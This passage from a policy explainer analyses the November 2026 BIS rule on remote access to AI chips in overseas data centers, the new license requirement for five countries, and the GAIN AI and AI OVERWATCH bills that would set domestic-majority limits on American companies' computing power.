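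#### Changes after delivery

The control continues to apply after the chips arrive. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese company, the data center's owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a license. Morrison Foerster says this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export. Anyone who buys an existing data center therefore has to check its customers as well as its equipment.

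BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. BIS now regulates the supply and use of chips in data centers where rentals to Chinese companies are large enough, but it still does not require a license for every such rental.

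Operators and suppliers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. They cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule, which exempts some foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts. A controlled chip remains subject to § 744.24 even when it is built into a foreign-made server.

BIS will review license applications case by case, without a presumption of approval or denial. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial for sending the most powerful chips to China. BIS could license a data center that serves a Chinese carmaker and refuse one that serves a leading AI developer. An operator can also cut off a remote customer, while chips already in China are much harder to recover.

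#### Data centers in the United States

The control probably does not apply to chips that stay in the United States. Installing chips in Ohio is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. BIS describes its targets as "overseas" and "foreign" data centers, although it also refers to data centers "wherever located". On the more natural reading, a Chinese company could still rent 10,000 H100s in Ohio without triggering § 744.24, but the older controls on weapons and military-intelligence uses would apply.

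If that reading is correct, the rule gives Chinese customers a reason to move their rented computing from Malaysia to the United States. This would increase the American share of the world's computing, but the increase would serve customers whose access BIS was trying to restrict.

### Recommender systems and existing services

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it did not consider them the same national security threat. ByteDance could therefore continue to use a foreign data center to select TikTok videos. The AI Diffusion Rule's share limits had no such exemption.

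The exemption will be difficult to enforce because the same chips can be used to recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. An operator that relies on the exemption will need to know who its customer is and what the customer is doing with the chips. Many customers will not want to share that information.

Data centers that already provided significant computing power to companies from Tier 3 have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a license. Filing an application by then is not enough. Operators that continue without a license "face future export restrictions", which could leave them unable to buy new chips. BIS mentions the recommender exemption right after this deadline, which suggests that the exemption also covers existing services.

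Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a separate grace period of 30 days, subject to conditions.

### Five more countries

The second control requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS said these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". All five were in Tier 2 under the AI Diffusion Rule, but the 2023 controls had not covered them. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

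The requirement does not apply to chips for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. Microsoft can therefore receive any number of chips for its own data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian company cannot. BIS has published instructions for the supplier reports and warns that the instructions may change.

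This exclusion also treats American companies differently from those of close allies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a British cloud company could have become a UVEU and placed up to 7 percent of its computing power in Malaysia without a license for each shipment. It now needs licenses there, as a Malaysian company does. Small buyers, such as a Brazilian university ordering 500 H100s, have also lost the low-performance exception.

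The wording may help foreign groups with American subsidiaries. BIS requires the company's headquarters *or* its ultimate parent to be in the United States, whereas the old exception for Tier 1 companies required *both* to be in Tier 1. Under a literal reading, a Brazilian group could own chips in São Paulo through a subsidiary with real headquarters in Texas. A Chinese group could not, because of the 2023 control on companies with Chinese parents.

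The exclusion less clearly covers an American developer that rents from a local owner. Morrison Foerster writes that it covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". If OpenAI rented a whole data center from a Malaysian company that owned the chips, the Malaysian company would normally be the consignee. The exclusion might apply if BIS regarded OpenAI as the end user, but a supplier would be taking a risk by assuming so.

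BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion. It might restrict imports from their countries, require new chip licenses or downgrade their status under US export controls. Companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

BIS presumes that certain advanced chips made by foreign plants are powerful data center chips, which makes them subject to the strictest controls. In a related change, it has reduced the ways that chip designers in places that need a license for AI chips can overcome that presumption. The change is meant to stop these designers from having their own advanced chips made in third countries without US oversight.

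### From location shares to customers and owners

The AI Diffusion Rule limited how much computing power an American company could place abroad, even if all its customers were American. The remote-access rule has no such limit. Its requirements depend mainly on whether Chinese companies use the computing power and, in the five countries, on whether an American company owns or uses the chips.

Suppose an American cloud company owns 1 million H100s and wants to install 100,000 of them in Malaysia. As a UVEU under the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have exceeded the 7 percent limit and needed BIS's permission to train a controlled model there. It now faces neither restriction. But if it rented 1,000 of the chips to ByteDance for training a small language model, it would need a license under § 744.24. The AI Diffusion Rule's restriction on renting out chips would not have applied, because it covered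 only the training of controlled models.

The exclusion for American companies does not cover such a rental, because it applies only to the requirement for the five countries. This matters to companies such as Oracle and Google, where ByteDance has been a major customer.

The new control covers only customers with a Tier 3 headquarters or parent, so other developers have more freedom than they had under paragraph 7. An Emirati developer without a Tier 3 parent can now rent American-owned chips in Norway for a frontier training run of any size.

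The remote-access rule addresses the problem of Chinese companies renting chips better than the share limits did, but it does not address the other concerns behind the AI Diffusion Rule. For example, it would not stop an American company from moving all its training to a country where the government might seize the chips.

The new approach also requires harder investigations. BIS could have checked the share limits by adding up inventories and inspecting buildings, but to enforce § 744.24 it has to trace the ownership of customers that may use shell companies and find out how much computing power each can use.

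### What a US company needs in each country

As of December 2026, the export regulations do not stop an American company from training its own frontier model in any of the five places in the table. The table covers a company that has its headquarters and ultimate parent in the United States, owns and operates the chips, and does not rent significant computing power to companies from Tier 3.

| Location | License for the chips | Other export requirements for the site | Condition on the training itself |
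|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | None for chips that stay in the country | None |
| Norway | No | A license if it later provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from Tier 3 | None |
| India | No | Same as Norway | None |
| United Arab Emirates | No for companies on BIS's approved list, probably yes for others | Same as Norway, plus approval of every recipient and end user to use the exemption | None in the regulations, but BIS could attach one to a license |
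| Malaysia | No, if the supplier files the required report | Same as Norway | None |

The entry for the United States follows from the rule's scope, which covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. The entries for Norway and India are based on Morrison Foerster's account of where chips now need a license. BIS restored the requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added the five countries, and neither Norway nor India is in those groups or among the five. The entry for Malaysia comes directly from BIS's exclusion for American companies.

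The UAE entry is based on the July 2026 exemption for named recipients, which Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) also describes. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) adds that the recipient and all end users must be approved, and that suppliers must still check for prohibited uses.

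The UAE had left Country Group D:4 before BIS restored the license requirement for that group in November. Unlisted companies probably still need a license because the July rule kept the requirement for the UAE by name.

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a UVEU would have needed BIS's authorization to train a controlled model in India, the UAE or Malaysia. The control on model weights is also gone, so the company can move the finished model between these sites, subject to the general restrictions on helping military, intelligence or weapons programs.

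A company that wanted to build in these countries could now choose among them mainly by power prices, construction speed and political risk. In Malaysia, it would have an advantage over local competitors, which need licenses for the same chips.

### First reactions and disputed points

Investors in Malaysia reacted immediately. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia, reports that shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35 percent on November 17. One day's trading is a poor guide to the rule's lasting effect. Malaysian owners of data center buildings could lose Chinese tenants and have more trouble buying chips, but could still lease to American cloud companies.

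Singapore's first response was more cautious. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports that Singapore was reviewing the controls. Both controls affect its companies, since chips sent to Singapore now need a license and Singaporean operators anywhere abroad must check for Chinese customers.

The most serious legal dispute is over whether earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions on this question "significant but contestable." Operators can reply that they relied on BIS's own advice that such access was not an export. Wiley likewise concludes that, before November 2026, US export controls did not prevent data centers from giving remote access to users in places where sending the chips would have required a license.

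BIS has a stronger case against projects where the company receiving the chips had a Chinese parent. Crowell & Moring points out that the 2023 license requirement covered such companies wherever they were located. Cases are more difficult when a Malaysian or Singaporean company bought the chips but a Chinese customer used nearly all of them, perhaps under a contract signed before the chips arrived.

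The answer affects more than the original buyers because it is illegal to knowingly deal in items tied to an export violation, a ban BIS had invoked against Huawei's chips. A bank that lent money against a Malaysian data center, or an American company that repairs its servers, could face penalties over a rental that everyone involved had thought was legal.

BIS issued the rule without advance notice or comment, citing its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule in much the same way, but gave companies four months to comply. Comments on the remote-access rule are due by January 19, 2027, 29 days before existing data centers must have their licenses. Operators may therefore have to decide whether to drop their Chinese customers before they know whether BIS will raise the threshold or clarify which data centers are linked.

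## Bills in Congress to restore a domestic majority

The remote-access rule lets an American company keep most of its AI chips abroad. A year earlier, some members of Congress had proposed returning to the 50 percent limit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), H.R. 5885, would have let a company export chips to its own foreign data centers without a license if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill about five and a half months after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

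On November 6, 2025, a bipartisan group of senators led by Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a near-identical bill, S. 3150, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). PolicySoup's bill tracker (*GAIN AI Act of 2025*) lists no action since the bill's referral to the Banking Committee.

### First refusal for American buyers

Under the best-known provision of the GAIN ("Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence") bill, a company would have had to offer advanced chips to Americans before it could get a license to sell them to a buyer from a "country of concern". These countries were China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and about two dozen others that are under a US arms embargo or that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism.

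The seller would have had to announce the sale publicly and wait 15 days (15 business days in the Senate bill) for American buyers to come forward. It would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, did not expect the sale to cause one within 12 months, and was not giving foreign customers better terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification.

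The right of first refusal would have affected who got the chips without controlling where they were installed. For example, an American cloud company could have outbid a Chinese one and installed the chips in Malaysia.

### The trusted-person test

The location condition was in a separate subsection, which created the status of "trusted United States person". A company with this status could have sent chips to any country that was not a country of concern without the usual licenses, as long as it owned and controlled the chips once they were running. To qualify, it would have needed security measures against smuggling and an annual audit or attestation. No entity based in a country of concern could own more than 10 percent of it. It also could not "transfer or install a majority" of its TPP outside the United States.

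BIS had used the same verbs in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the same threshold, since a majority is anything over 50 percent. The table compares the two tests.

| | Share limits in the AI Diffusion Rule | Trusted-person test in the GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies headquartered in Tier 1 | American companies only |
| Minimum in the United States | 50 percent, for US-headquartered companies | 50 percent |
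| Limit on Tier 2 countries together | 25 percent | None |
| Limit on one country | 7 percent in Tier 2 | None |
| Chips counted | The most powerful category (3A090.a), including those of parents and subsidiaries | A wider range of data center chips, with no rule on parents or subsidiaries |
| What the company gained | Shipments to approved data centers in Tier 1 and Tier 2 without individual licenses | Shipments without the usual licenses to any country not of concern |
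| Who checked | BIS, using inventories filed twice a year | An auditor or the company itself, once a year |
| Training frontier models abroad | BIS authorization needed outside Tier 1 | No restriction |

The biggest difference from the AI Diffusion Rule is that the GAIN AI Act has no limit per country. A company with 1 million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in Saudi Arabia under the rule, but 500,000 under the act. To own as much computing power in the UAE as Epoch AI expects at Stargate UAE, a company would have needed 29 million H100-equivalents worldwide under the rule, but about 4 million under the act, which Google already had at the end of 2025.

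The bill would therefore have protected the American share of each company's computing, but it would not have stopped a company from depending heavily on one foreign government. It would also have let a developer train its most advanced model in Abu Dhabi without seeking approval, provided enough of its other chips stayed in the United States.

#### What BIS would have had to decide

Both bills left the details to BIS, including the date of measurement and the penalty for falling short. BIS would also have had to decide whether a company's "aggregate" computing power included chips it rented. For example, a developer that owned 100,000 H100s in Texas and rented 300,000 in Norway would have passed the test if only owned chips counted. If rented chips counted too, only a quarter of its computing power would have been in the United States, and it would have failed.

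The definition of an advanced chip was broader than in the AI Diffusion Rule. It included chips with a TPP of 2,400, or even 1,600, if they packed enough computing power into a small area, and chips with very fast memory whatever their TPP. These weaker chips would have made little difference to most companies' shares, because the test counted total computing power rather than the number of chips.

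A more serious problem was that the exemption in both bills, read literally, might not have freed a trusted company from the main license it needed for Abu Dhabi. The exemption named §§ 742.4 and 744.23 of the export regulations, but BIS had put the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips in § 742.6. This looks like a drafting error, since later bills with the same exemption name § 742.6 instead.

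#### Differences between the House and Senate bills

The House and Senate bills worded the majority condition and the limit on foreign ownership almost identically. The Senate bill added a preference for chips and parts from factories that "support the revival of semiconductor manufacturing in the United States", without specifying how strong the preference had to be. The annual audit did not cover this preference, so a company could have kept its status without proving where its chips came from.

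The Senate bill gave BIS 90 days to write the rules, and the House bill gave it 120. The Senate bill, unlike the House bill, also specified that sellers would not have to publish prices, contract terms, delivery dates or customers' names when they offered chips to Americans.

### The arguments over the bill

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, made the fullest case for the trusted-person status in a War on the Rocks article, *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (Fedasiuk, 2025). He called it the bill's most significant provision and said critics had widely overlooked it. He argued that the conditions were "not onerous", because American cloud companies already met most of them, and that the exemption would speed up their projects in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh, Tokyo and Singapore.

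Fedasiuk was probably right about the burden. The five largest American cloud companies had at least about 61 percent of their combined computing power in the United States, so as a group they could have increased their foreign computing power by more than half without adding any at home. After that, they would have had to match any computing power added abroad with an equal amount in the United States, which could have limited their growth abroad if electricity shortages had slowed construction at home.

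However, he overstated the benefit. The exemption would have mattered in the Gulf, but when he wrote in November 2025, BIS was not enforcing any license requirement for an American company's chips in places like Tokyo or Singapore.

#### The comparison with the AI Diffusion Rule

Trade attorney Thomas Howell argued the opposite in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He wrote that the bill would "resurrect key features" of the AI Diffusion Rule. As an example, he compared first refusal to a requirement that chip companies keep at least half of their production for domestic users. But the AI Diffusion Rule's 50 percent limit applied to data center owners, so Nvidia could have sold most of its output abroad without violating it.

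The comparison is accurate for the trusted-person test, which Howell did not discuss. But for that test, the bill would have restored only the limit that the largest companies could meet most easily, and left out the 7 percent limit, which had drawn much of the criticism from companies such as Oracle.

#### Whether Americans were short of chips

Howell also denied that there was a chip shortage, the problem first refusal was meant to solve. He quoted Nvidia's assurance that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's statement in July 2025 that there were enough chips for the next couple of years. The bill's sponsors disagreed. In an early version, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), Banks and Warren wrote that Americans had to wait "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips.

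Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argued that electricity was becoming a tighter limit than chips. It quoted Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who said the company had been short of space or power in recent years, not processors. Yet Microsoft supported the bill. Fedasiuk suggested that it wanted the license exemption more than the right of first refusal. It may instead have wanted priority over Chinese competitors in case chips became scarce later.

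Brookings' other objections to first refusal were that a foreign buyer would pay less for chips if an American could take over the deal at the last minute, and that public notices would help rival chipmakers in their own negotiations. The Senate's confidentiality clause partly addresses the second objection, but a notice would still reveal that a sale was under way. Brookings also thought the definition of a backlog was too vague because it depended on "commercially standard" delivery times, so officials could have second-guessed a chipmaker whose own suppliers were late.

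### The defense bill for fiscal 2026

The measure's best chance of becoming law was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Banks and Warren offered an early version as an amendment to that bill on September 2, 2025. That version would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere except three groups of partner countries, and it included a right of first refusal. It did not include trusted-person status or any condition on where a company kept its own chips.

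The Senate passed its defense bill with a GAIN AI provision on October 9. A law-firm summary published by Mondaq lists four certifications that chipmakers would have had to make, including one that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home market. The summary does not mention a trusted-person exemption. The House bill had no equivalent provision because a proposal from Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi never reached a floor vote.

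Since September, White House AI adviser David Sacks had been urging Senate Republicans to drop the provision. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration thought it would undermine the strategy of selling American chips worldwide and conflict with recent deals to sell them to China. Sacks warned that China was quickly reducing its reliance on American chips, and that the United States could lose the AI race to Huawei if American companies could not sell widely.

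By November 20, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) lists Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the opponents, and Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation among the supporters. Amazon also supported the measure.

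Fedasiuk replied that the administration was opposing its own policy. President Trump had promised to spread American AI abroad, and the trusted-person exemption would have written a faster route for American data centers into law. He also warned that the likely alternative, the SAFE Act (then a draft), was harsher. By his account, it would have made BIS refuse licenses for chips more powerful than Nvidia's H20 for at least several months, with no trusted-person exemption and therefore no domestic-majority test attached to one.

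Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defense bill. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, treats the omission as a victory for Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited the Capitol on December 3. President Trump signed the defense act on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

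Part of the first-refusal idea still became policy a month later. Under a BIS rule of January 15, 2026, companies seeking export licenses for certain chips must certify that the exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). BIS did not require them to offer the chips to Americans first, and the certification does not limit how much computing power a company can install abroad.

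### The AI OVERWATCH Act

On the day President Trump signed the defense act, Representative Brian Mast and six colleagues introduced H.R. 6875, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), which would restore a domestic majority. The bill's main purpose is to let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. BIS would have to send each license to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale.

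Mast's bill also contains the trusted-person exemption, with the same ban on placing a majority of a company's computing power outside the United States. Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) keeps the ban too. The table traces the ban from one proposal to the next.

| Proposal | Majority of computing power must not be abroad | License requirements waived |
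|---|---|---|
| Senate GAIN AI amendment, September 2025 | No | None for trusted companies |
| House GAIN AI Act, October 2025 | Yes | §§ 742.4 and 744.23 |
| Senate GAIN AI Act, November 2025 | Yes | §§ 742.4 and 744.23 |
| SAFE Act draft, as Fedasiuk described it | No | None for trusted companies |
| House AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in December 2025 | Yes | §§ 742.6 and 744.23 |
| Senate AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in April 2026 | Yes | §§ 742.6 and 744.23 |

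The OVERWATCH bills fix several weaknesses in the GAIN AI Act. They let a trusted company's subsidiaries own the chips, which matters because companies often hold foreign data centers through local subsidiaries. The Senate version also applies the 10 percent ownership limit to the combined holdings of all investors from countries of concern. Under the earlier wording, two Chinese investors might each have held 9 percent.

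The House version names only six countries of concern and would let trusted companies ship without the two licenses to all others, including some under a US arms embargo. The Senate version excludes every arms-embargoed country, along with Hong Kong and Macau. It also requires trusted companies to check who their customers are.

Both versions would have BIS consider extending the exemption to allies, but neither specifies how the majority condition would apply to allied companies. A British company might have to keep half of its chips in the United Kingdom, in the United States, or in the allied countries as a group, and each choice would serve a different purpose.

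The bills include a second, looser test of location. Before approving a sale to China, BIS would have to certify that the sale would not harm the American advantage in "total nationally-installed processing power". This test compares national totals and applies only to licenses for countries of concern. It would not apply if an American company built a data center in Saudi Arabia instead of Ohio, even though that would also reduce the computing power installed in the United States.

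#### What trusted status would be worth now

The exemption would now add little, because American companies already need no license for their own chips in most countries. Trusted status would mainly help in places such as Saudi Arabia, where every company still needs a license, and the Emirates, where companies not on BIS's list, such as CoreWeave, still need one.

The OVERWATCH bills also would not waive § 744.24, the new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies.

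Trusted status would be voluntary, as universal validated status was under the AI Diffusion Rule. An American company that never applied would still need individual licenses for Saudi Arabia, but would otherwise lose little.
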